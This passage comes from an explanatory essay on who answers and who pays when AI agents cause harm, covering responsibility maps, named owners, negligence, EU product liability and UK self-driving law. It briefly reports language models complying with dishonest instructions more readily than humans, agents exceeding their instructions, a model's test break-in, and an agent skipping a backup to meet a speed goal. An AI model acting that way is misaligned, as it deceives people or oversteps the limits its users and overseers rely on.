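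Such studies can show what people tend to think and which facts change their minds, which can help a company predict public reaction or a court guard against jury bias. They cannot settle who deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong. An experiment can still weaken a judgement by showing that it depends on something irrelevant, or that people ignore a fact they themselves consider important, but whether a fact matters has to be argued separately. Participants also read short descriptions that leave out most of what the NTSB spent a year and a half investigating, so their answers are a better guide to first reactions than to considered judgements.

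### Vague commands

People can also act in advance to make blame harder to assign. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues gave people a task in which they could earn more by lying. In the basic version, participants saw a die roll and received more money for reporting a higher number. Some delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied whether they instructed it by stating an explicit rule for what to report, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

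Participants asked for more cheating when they could choose examples or set a goal than when they had to spell out a rule. Moving a dial towards profit gets much the same result as writing "report a six whenever you see a one", but the person doesn't have to order a lie explicitly. Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. The models were far more likely than the humans to comply with fully dishonest instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

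A vague command can pass every check that applies to it. Suppose a manager tells an agent to finish the month's maintenance as quickly as possible. The instruction is well formed, the manager has the authority to give it, and it mentions nothing harmful. The agent makes a plan that skips an optional backup, and the plan also passes its checks. If data is lost, the manager can say that nobody told the agent to skip the backup, and the agent's vendor can say that the agent pursued the goal it was given. A human assistant might have asked whether speed mattered more than the backup, and the manager would then have had to decide.

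The experiments were about small lies for money, so they do not show that people use vague commands to hide their part in accidents. Most people probably give agents general goals because it saves time, as Alexey Grigorev did with Claude Code. Vagueness is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, but the person who gives a vague command still has to answer for it. They can explain what they expected the agent to do, which harms they ruled out, and why they left the rest open. An organisation can make this easier by requiring commands to state what the agent must not sacrifice to reach its goal.

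### Mapping responsibilities

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York propose mapping each actor's part in an accident. The map links each actor to a decision, action or omission and labels the link with the type of responsibility involved. They drew two maps of the Tempe accident. The first shows what each party was supposed to do. Uber had to analyse risks, develop the software, and train and monitor its drivers. The software had to warn of collisions, the driver had to watch and intervene, and the federal regulator had to oversee testing.

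In the second version, they added words such as "late" and "insufficient" to mark what had gone wrong, and changed the labels to match. People and organisations that had fallen short became answerable or liable, but the software could only become a cause. The map shows a chain of shortfalls leading to the driver. Uber's inadequate risk analysis did not produce good safety requirements for the software, which then gave its warning too late. Uber also did not monitor whether drivers paid attention. Ryan and colleagues conclude that these shortfalls increased the burden on Vasquez and made her more likely to become a liability sink.

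The map is less informative about who inside Uber should answer. The accident report does not name the people who made the company's decisions, so the map shows Uber as a single actor, and the problem of many hands remains. The map also relies on facts that an investigation had already found. Before an accident, analysts would have to identify the right roles themselves. The team had earlier tested the bow-tie diagram, a standard method that sets out a hazard's causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The diagram would have left out several roles and causes that the NTSB later identified (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023, *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*).

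#### A tool for diabetes clinics

The York team's second map covers an AI tool, still in development, that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication such as a heart attack within six months. The clinician treats the prediction as a second opinion and can disagree with it. The records used to train the tool contained about 20 times as many entries from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the less deprived group. The tool may therefore make more mistakes about more deprived patients, who already have more difficulty getting care.

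When the team looked for someone responsible for this, they found nobody whose job was to collect data for training an AI system. Clinic staff had kept the records for ordinary care, and each missing entry made almost no difference by itself. The team added the task of compensating for the bias to the map and gave it to the developer, who could use statistical methods to fill in some of the missing values. The developer would also have to disclose the remaining risk.

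The clinician could still become a liability sink. Ryan and colleagues argue that the disclosure would at least give clinicians grounds to question a prediction about a deprived patient and to justify disagreeing with it. But it could also hurt a clinician who follows a wrong prediction, because a lawyer could point out that the developer had warned them. A warning is fair to clinicians only if they have time to act on it and another way to assess the patient. The team has not yet tested the maps in a formal study with safety engineers, so it is unclear how well the maps would work on a real project.

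### One named owner for each agent

A simpler proposal is to name one person accountable for each AI agent. MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group convened an expert panel in September 2026 that led to similar advice. According to SmarterArticles, one recommendation is "Name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible.

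There is a good case for naming in advance a person who will answer for what an agent does. That person has a reason to ask what the agent can do and to object if the answer is unsatisfactory. Naming an owner also makes it harder for a company to put an agent to work without anyone having considered the risk. After a loss, customers and investigators can more quickly find somebody who can explain it.

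A company may name the wrong person as the owner. SmarterArticles argues that the owner may be an employee who approved somebody else's design but couldn't examine it properly or do much to prevent its use. The panel also recommends that companies "Govern the system, not the agent", which extends responsibility to the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what to use it for. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, but a company can put a name on a form much more easily than it can work out how several parties share responsibility.

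Interviews with workers suggest that this is already a problem. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 study by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, who interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI systems they had used at work for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The researchers distinguish three roles for the AI:

| Role of the AI | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
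|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The worker | Make the final decision and answer for it |
| Arbiter | The AI, for example by refusing a loan | Explain the decision to the person affected |
| Manager | The AI by default, for example by setting a schedule | Justify any departure from it |

The mismatch between authority and accountability was greatest when the AI was an arbiter. One finance worker said that the system decides, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." These workers needed reasons they could pass on, and a way to report circumstances the system could not take into account, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they could neither change nor fully explain. When the AI was a manager, workers could overrule it in theory, but they had to justify doing so.

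The researchers chose the 16 workers for contrast, so the interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are. They also did not interview the managers who had bought the systems. SmarterArticles cites a longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, who also found that companies expected workers to justify AI decisions they had not made.

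In Smith's sense, these workers are not answerable for the decisions, because the decisions do not reflect their judgement. A loan officer who reads out a refusal is more like a spokesperson, and should answer for being honest and passing on objections. The person who chose the system and its lending criteria should answer for the refusal. A company that calls the officer the system's owner confuses these two duties.

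A person can therefore fairly answer for an agent only if they have the authority to stop or change it, enough information to know when to do so, and time to act. Wang and Liu's responsibility anchor comes close to this, since an anchor can reject the residual risk. Vasquez had the authority to take control of the car, but not to restore the Volvo's braking or bring back the second employee. It would have been fair to make her answer for watching the road, but not for the test programme.

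Assigning each agent a well-chosen owner would not have prevented the loss in the two-copy example. Each owner could have correctly confirmed that their agent followed its rule, and still no one would have been responsible for the danger. The firm also needed to make someone responsible for everything that could alter the two copies and give that person the power to require a lock.

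## Liability rules that look for a fault or a defect

Naming a person to answer for an AI agent does not entitle anyone to compensation for harm the agent causes. To win damages, a customer in the two-copy example would usually have to prove that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. Either can be difficult to prove when every component behaved validly.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

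Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss. Reasonable care depends on what a sensible person in the defendant's position would have done, so a company can be negligent even if its software met its specification.

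The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A tug's crew had adjusted the ropes on a row of barges in New York Harbor, and a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. With someone aboard to raise the alarm, nearby boats could have kept it afloat. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

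B < P × L

Hand decided that the attendant should have been aboard during working hours because the harbour was crowded and busy. The barge's owner therefore bore part of the loss, although the tug's crew had set it adrift.

In the two-copy example, B is the $30,000 a year that the lock would have cost, and L is $4 million. The result depends on P:

| Chance of an overlap each year | Expected loss each year | Cost of the lock | Careless to omit it? |
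|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| 0.75% | $30,000 | $30,000 | Borderline |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $30,000 | No |

At 2%, the firm was careless and could have to compensate its customers, but at 0.5% it was not careless and they recover nothing under this rule, even though the plan, the command and the lost data are the same. A customer's claim could therefore depend on whether an analyst's estimate was above or below 0.75%. For a new combination of AI agents, there may be nobody with enough experience to make such an estimate. A firm cannot avoid liability just by not making one, because the court can consider what a reasonable firm would have found out.

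The firm's $4 million estimate also covered only its own loss, but a court would count other people's losses too. If the customers stood to lose another $3 million, the expected loss at 0.5% would be $35,000 a year, and omitting the lock would be careless after all.

A court must also consider what each precaution adds to the others. Suppose the firm could have told operators to check the planner's schedule before replacing a disk. This would have cost $5,000 a year in staff time and cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%. Omitting the instruction would be careless, because it would save $60,000 a year in expected losses. But with the instruction in place, the lock would prevent only the remaining $20,000 a year, and the firm could reasonably do without it. Safety engineers might disagree, since MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures below design changes.

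Other parties would be harder to sue. The operator was not careless, because nothing on the screen suggested a danger. At 0.5%, the integrator might have been careless not to warn the firm, since it could have done so with almost no effort. But the firm already had its own estimate, so a warning would probably not have prevented the loss. The firm helped to cause the loss, but at 0.5% it was not careless.

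Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lacked working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Standards for AI agents are still forming. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once those standards become firmer, according to a summary of its analysis in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

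Even a careless firm may not have to pay, because courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no physical property was damaged. The customers might then have to rely on their contracts with the firm, which may limit what they can recover.

### Defective products and sound parts

A claimant who cannot prove carelessness may be able to show that a product was defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, so a component that matches its specification does not have one. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative. It can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

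The planner might have a design defect even if the firm was right to do without a lock. One reasonable alternative would be a planner that makes a temporary third copy before it erases B. Suppose the vendor has 200 customers like the firm, each with a 0.5% chance of losing $4 million in a year. The firm could consider only its own expected loss of $20,000 a year. Across all 200 customers, the expected losses add up to $4 million a year, so a change that cost the vendor $500,000 would be well worth making.

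American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product at all. If it does, the vendor has a further defence as the supplier of a part. Section 5 of the products liability volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998) covers harm from a product that contains someone else's component. The component's supplier is liable in two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and its defect caused the harm.
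2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

The supplier of a sound part is therefore liable only in the second situation. The rule exists because a company selling valves or switches cannot be expected to understand every machine its customers build with them. Making a part to the buyer's specification does not count as substantial participation, and neither does giving technical advice about the part alone.

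If the vendor merely let the integrator download the planner, and the planner was sound, the vendor would not be liable. It could be liable if its engineers had helped decide which disks the planner and the maintenance tool would share. This gives vendors a reason to stay out of integration work, where they might have noticed the missing lock. Vendors with valuable knowledge may still take part if customers pay them to, but the vendors' lawyers have grounds to advise against it.

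The rule also requires a finished product that is defective. If the integrator sold the firm only a few days' work connecting two tools that the firm already owned, a court might regard that as a service. The customers would then again have to prove negligence.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, includes software in its definition of a product (Article 4(1)). The manufacturer of a defective product is strictly liable, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove the defect.

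The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products. If the vendor sold the planner in 2025, the firm's customers would generally need to rely on the 1985 directive.

The firm itself could not claim for its $4 million, because Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, meaning human beings. Article 6 also covers lost data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes. Customers could therefore claim if the disks held their family photographs, but probably not if the disks held the firm's sales records about them. These limits also mean that the Directive would not have helped PocketOS or the car rental firms that lost their bookings.

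#### Products that work together

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than people are entitled to expect. Article 7(2)(d), the provision most relevant to composition failures, requires courts to consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection.

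The vendor could easily foresee that customers would replace disks and use other software to do it. A court could therefore find the planner defective because it checked copy A once and did nothing to ensure that A would survive the rebuild. It would not matter that the planner passed every check in the vendor's specification. The maker of the maintenance tool might be liable for the same reason, since its tool checked B only once.

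This is a significant improvement on judging each part alone, but it depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. A vendor can foresee another maintenance tool but may be unable to foresee what an unknown company's agent will do next year. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

The vendor's duties can continue after the sale. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the manufacturer still controls the software that caused the defect, or if the defect comes from the lack of a necessary safety update that is still within its control. So a vendor that could update the planner, and learned that it was colliding with other tools, could be liable for leaving it unchanged.

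#### Makers of components

If the integrator combined the planner and the maintenance tool into a new product and sold it, the integrator would be that product's manufacturer. Under Article 8(1), it would be liable for defects in the product, including those caused by parts it had integrated. The maker of a part would also be liable if a defect in that part made the whole product defective.

Article 11(1)(f) gives the part's maker a defence similar to the American rule. The maker is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. In the two-copy example, the vendor would argue that the integrator should have designed the connection with a lock.

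A firm that joined the tools itself might count as a manufacturer too, because Article 4(10) includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But the Directive's articles contain no test for when two connected programs become one product. If they remain two products, nobody is the manufacturer of the combination, and a claimant has to find a defect in one of them.

#### What a court can presume

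Claimants often know little about how software works, so Article 10 lets courts presume some of what they would otherwise have to prove. These presumptions were written with hidden defects in mind, and they help less when the parts were valid:

| Condition | What the court presumes | Use in the two-copy example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | Useful only if a company withholds its records |
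| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | The product was defective | None, unless such a rule required a lock or a third copy |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Doubtful, because both tools did what their makers intended |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Useful once the claimant has established a defect |
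| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Either or both | Limited, because the logs already show what happened |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They would help a claimant more if several companies' agents had exchanged thousands of messages before the loss and nobody could explain the result. The claimant would still have to show that a defect was likely, and complexity alone does not show that.

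A manufacturer also has a defence if existing scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. A vendor that had never heard of locks could not use the defence, because locks are a familiar solution to this kind of collision. The defence might protect the maker of an AI agent that interacted with other agents in a way no researcher could yet have detected.

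#### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states had to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, three states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had done so by August, twelve had published drafts, and the remaining twelve had not. Nicolas reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December.

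These delays matter because the Directive does not apply directly in member states, as the law firm Covington (2025) points out. A customer in a country without a new law may be unable to use the new rules against a private company. National laws will also differ. Finland, for example, plans not to offer the defence based on scientific knowledge, while Germany is keeping it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sued over somebody's fault rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves negligence claims to each country's own law. Even if adopted, the directive would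 have done little for victims of a composition failure, because they would still have had to show that somebody was at fault.

### How several parties share liability

More than one company may be liable for the same harm. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover a share from the others. Under several liability, each pays only its own share.

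Whether liability is joint and several or only several matters most when one defendant cannot pay. Suppose a court finds the vendor 60% responsible and the integrator 40% responsible for $600,000 of damage to customers' photographs, and the integrator is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the vendor pays $600,000 and has little chance of recovering the integrator's $240,000. Under several liability, the vendor pays $360,000 and the customers lose the rest.

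Article 12 of the European Union's Directive provides for joint and several liability. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the vendor could not pay less by pointing to the operator's command. It might pay less if the injured customer was at fault. The companies' contracts can affect how they later divide the compensation between them, but under Article 15 a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

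All of this applies only to companies that are already liable. Two makers of sound products do not become jointly liable just because their products together caused harm.

#### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped a phone and reached for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

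McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that the car was not defective. It pointed out that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. But the jury decided that how Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

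On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. CBT News gives the amounts that Tesla was ordered to pay:

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, divided between them | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million. Florida generally uses several liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's 67%. Under Article 13 of the EU Directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position could not pay less compensation because of a driver's mistake if a defect in the car had also caused the harm. The punitive damages were against Tesla alone because they are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

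Juries do not have to use a formula to set such percentages. If the car's design and McGee's driving were both necessary for the crash, an unweighted Shapley division would assign half the responsibility to each. The jury in effect gave McGee's conduct about twice the weight of Tesla's. That weighting reflects a judgement about how badly each behaved, and another jury could reasonably have reached a different figure.

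In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict against Tesla, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending that summer. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups asked the appeals court to set aside the verdict and reject a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court rejects such a duty, it will be harder to treat a missing safeguard as a defect when competitors also lack it.

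McGee was not watching the road, so the crash was not a pure composition failure. But the verdict shows that a jury can find a company partly responsible for how its product and its users behave together, even when a user made the more obvious mistake. A plaintiff would still have to persuade a jury that the product was defective or the company careless, which is easier when the danger is a distracted driver than an unusual interaction between two pieces of software.

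### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by claiming that the system autonomously caused the harm.

In the two-copy example, the firm could not defend itself by saying that the planner decided when to erase copy B. It could still argue that the risk was too small to justify a lock. Under the law, defendants can dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The vendor could blame the integrator, and the integrator could say that it had no reason to expect the overlap.

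AB 316 therefore removes a defence without creating a new ground for liability. The customers would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other basis for their claim. The law is most useful where a person or company did something wrong and tries to blame the machine, but it does not help if nobody did anything wrong.

### Gaps in the law for AI agents

American law has no single set of rules for harm by AI agents. Stanciuc (October 2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted to rely on lawsuits, without new regulations, to keep AI safe. Lawsuits can deter carelessness only if companies expect to lose them, and according to Stanciuc, experts doubted whether existing law covered agents that go beyond their instructions.

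Claimants can try several routes, including agency law, which covers people and companies that act for others. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply agency law and consider whether the company that deployed an AI system authorised its conduct. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a court allowed discrimination claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday's AI tool had acted as an agent of the employers. Workday could therefore face liability directly, along with its customers.

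An agent that works on somebody else's system may need the system owner's permission as well as its user's. Perplexity's shopping agent logged into Amazon accounts with the account holders' permission, but in March 2026 a federal court ordered a preliminary halt because Amazon had not authorised the access. The case went to an appeals court. If the ruling stands, an agent that follows its user's instructions exactly can still break the law because another company objects.

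Companies can agree in advance who will pay for a loss, but Frankfurt Kurnit notes that their contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. It also warns that assigning responsibility becomes much harder when agents from different vendors are linked in one process. Each vendor may have a contract with the next, while the person at the end may have a contract with only one vendor or none.

#### The developer of the underlying model

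An agent often runs on a general-purpose AI model that another company developed. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds important gaps in liability for agents, especially in the liability of these model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

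The rules on components help explain why developers are hard to hold liable. Suppose a developer supplied the model inside the planner but did not choose the planner's rule, connect the planner to the disks or know about the maintenance tool. Under the American rule, the developer would be the supplier of a sound component who took no part in integrating it. Under the EU Directive, it could argue that any defect came from the planner's design. In negligence, it could argue that it had no way to foresee this use among thousands of others.

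Each defence is reasonable for a single accident, but the developer may know more than anyone else about how the model behaves, and it can change the model for every customer at once. If many different agents make the same kind of mistake, the developer may be best placed to prevent it, even though no single victim can easily show that the model was defective.

The computer scientist Mark Burgess would place responsibility further from the developer. His paper *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts can each make commitments only about their own behaviour. A part can refuse an offer it receives, so responsibility lies with the part that accepts the offer and acts on it. A language model only returns text, and the software around it determines whether to act on that text. Burgess therefore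 holds the integrator responsible for acting on the model's reply, and the owner ultimately responsible for the agent.

This is a theory of cause and control with no legal authority behind it, but it is practical because the owner is usually easier to identify than whichever of many suppliers influenced an action. It is less fair when the owner cannot tell a good reply from a bad one. Someone who buys a planner may have no way to check its reasoning, and the developer should not be able to pass on every risk by saying the buyer was free to refuse. Burgess partly allows for this, since negligence by any party could shift the balance of blame.

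Much of this difficulty did not arise in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the test. The difficulty is greater when one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it.

### When nobody is liable

The customers can lose under all these rules even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the chance of an overlap was 0.5% a year and the firm had counted everybody's losses, so that leaving out the lock was reasonable. Suppose also that the vendor had no affordable way to make the planner safer and had given adequate warnings. If the customers were businesses, the EU Directive would not cover their data. They would have no claim in negligence or for a defective product, so they would bear the loss unless a contract provided otherwise.

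An unforeseeable interaction can have the same result for ordinary people. Suppose two companies' agents meet on the open internet, each follows reasonable rules, and together they delete somebody's photographs. If neither company could have anticipated the other agent's behaviour, neither was careless. The EU's rule on interconnected products covers only reasonably foreseeable effects, so it would not apply. Nobody integrated the agents, so there is no finished product whose manufacturer could be liable.

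Under Article 2(2), the Directive also does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer wrote the planner and the firm downloaded it, the customers could not use the Directive against the volunteer, even if the planner was defective. They would have to show that the firm or someone else was careless, and they would probably fail if the firm had tested the planner properly and had good reason to trust it.

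In each of these cases, somebody chose to run the system and expected to benefit from it. Those facts do not establish liability under a rule that requires a fault or a defect, so the people who lost their data go uncompensated for an accident they had no say in.

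## Legal rules that name the responsible party in advance

Lawmakers can decide in advance who pays, so that victims don't have to find a fault. They choose a party by its role, such as owner, employer or insurer, and that party owes compensation whenever a certain kind of harm occurs. A court may still have to establish what happened and who held the role, but nobody has to show that a product was defective or that someone was careless.

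### Strict and vicarious liability

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness. The EU's Product Liability Directive imposes it only for defective products. English law goes further for dangerous animals. Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the damage it does, even if the cage was sound.

Suppose the law made the firm in the two-copy example strictly liable to its customers, who stood to lose $3 million on top of the firm's own $4 million. If the chance of an overlap was 0.4% a year, the expected loss would be $28,000, less than the $30,000 cost of the lock, so the firm would omit the lock. If the data then disappeared, the firm would owe its customers $3 million. Under a negligence rule, it would owe them nothing, because omitting the lock was reasonable.

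Strict liability therefore does not always produce more safeguards than negligence. Its main effect at 0.4% is to move the cost of a reasonable risk from the customers to the firm that chose to take it. The court also no longer has to estimate the risk, because the firm does so with its own money at stake. Since the firm pays for every accident, not only those caused by carelessness, it also has a reason to consider running these jobs less often.

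Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer is usually liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer hired and supervised that person carefully. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies American law on principals and agents to AI agents, though the law doesn't fit them perfectly. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents instead of people, and notes that it would be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable for what the agents do.

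Even if the law treated the planner as an employee, vicarious liability would do little to help victims of a composition failure. It makes an employer liable for a wrong committed by an employee, so it requires a wrong. The operator committed none, and an employee who did what the planner did would not have committed one either.

Lawmakers can also assign responsibility for contracts by role. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, mention a United Nations model law under which the user of an automated contracting system is responsible for the deals it makes, unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

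### Charging whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. This party, the cheapest avoider, may have done nothing wrong. The purpose is to place the cost on someone who can compare it with the cost of prevention and act on the result.

If the vendor has 200 customers like the firm, a one-time $500,000 safeguard in the planner comes to $2,500 per customer, whereas 200 separate locks would cost $6 million a year. The vendor is therefore the cheapest avoider. It may also be the cheapest insurer. If each firm has a 0.5% chance of a loss each year, the vendor can expect about one loss a year among the 200. It could cover $3 million in compensation by adding $15,000 a year to each firm's price. A person whose records are on the disks would find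 it much harder to buy such cover.

Lawmakers rarely know what it would cost each party to prevent a harm, and the party that can do so at the lowest cost may differ from case to case. So it helps to name a party that can bargain with the others. If the law makes the firm pay and the vendor can prevent the loss for less, the firm has a reason to ask the vendor for the safeguard or to buy from another vendor. The customers cannot negotiate with the vendor, and most do not know it exists.

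In *liability rules and standards*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asks whether AI companies should bear more responsibility if they are better able to identify and reduce risks. LawAI, a research institute, told Congress that liability should compensate victims, correct market failures and encourage safety, but that AI could lead the law to penalise the wrong actors.

One objection to strict liability is that it can punish careful parties. At 0.4%, the firm made a sensible decision and would still owe $3 million. A defender can reply that compensation is a business expense and does not imply that the firm acted wrongly. That reply is fair for a large company with insurance, but less persuasive for a small one that closes as a result, or that never offers a useful service because it cannot get insurance.

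Naming one party can also make the others less careful. If the vendor had to pay for every loss, including the firm's own, the firm would have little reason to tell operators to check the planner's schedule, even though this would be cheap and effective. Lawmakers can reduce compensation when the claimant was careless, or let the party that pays recover money from others at fault. Both remedies bring back some of the argument about fault, though usually between companies and after the customers have their money.

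A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a small hosting company with $1 million is liable for the customers' $3 million loss. If the chance of that loss is 2% a year, the customers' expected loss is $60,000 a year, but the company's is at most $20,000, so it would not buy a $30,000 lock. Compulsory insurance would protect the customers, but it would give the company a reason to buy the lock only if the insurer charged less to companies that had one.

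### Self-driving vehicles in Great Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns roles before a vehicle goes on the road. A vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching in case they need to step in. The government must authorise it. Reed and colleagues describe part of the scheme as effectively a driving test for vehicles.

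Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This company must be of good repute, have enough money and be competent to keep the vehicle safe and legal for as long as the authorisation lasts. Regulators can fine it and can order it to fix a problem or provide redress to those affected. The authorisation covers the whole car, so the company cannot blame a supplier's radar for how the car drives. Within a single vehicle, this closes the gap in responsibility that composition failures usually expose, because one company has to answer for how the parts work together.

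Vehicles that carry only passengers, with nobody ready to drive, will need a licensed operator. In this Act, that means a company, such as a robotaxi firm, that oversees the journey and deals with breakdowns and other problems.

In other vehicles, a person sits where they could take over the driving. The Act calls this person the user in charge and gives them immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light. The vehicle can issue a transition demand, a warning that the person must take control, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for taking control runs out. The user in charge remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

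This rule is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, at least in criminal law. It would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, though, because Uber's test car needed someone to watch the road and so would not have counted as self-driving.

#### Who pays the victim first

An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to compensate the injured person if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not need to prove a defect. If the vehicle is lawfully uninsured, as some vehicles owned by public bodies are, the owner pays.

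Suppose two self-driving cars both check a lane, correctly find it empty, move into it at the same moment and injure a cyclist. Each car passed its own checks, so this is a composition failure. The cyclist can still claim from an insurer, because the law covers accidents that a vehicle only partly caused. The insurer can try to recover the money from anyone else liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. If there was no defect and nobody was careless, the insurers bear the loss.

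The 2018 Act therefore shifts the search for a fault to the insurer, which has engineers, lawyers and time. The insurer's duty to pay has exceptions. A policy can exclude or limit payments to an insured person who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they knew was critical for safety. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their negligence in letting it drive itself was the only cause of the accident.

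Parliament passed the 2024 Act in May of that year, but much of the detail depends on later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced it would bring forward a permit scheme for pilot self-driving taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The insurance rules of the 2018 Act have been in force since 2021, but have little practical effect until the government authorises vehicles.

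### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also assigns responsibility by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of their duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide who gets credit or help keep the electricity supply safe.

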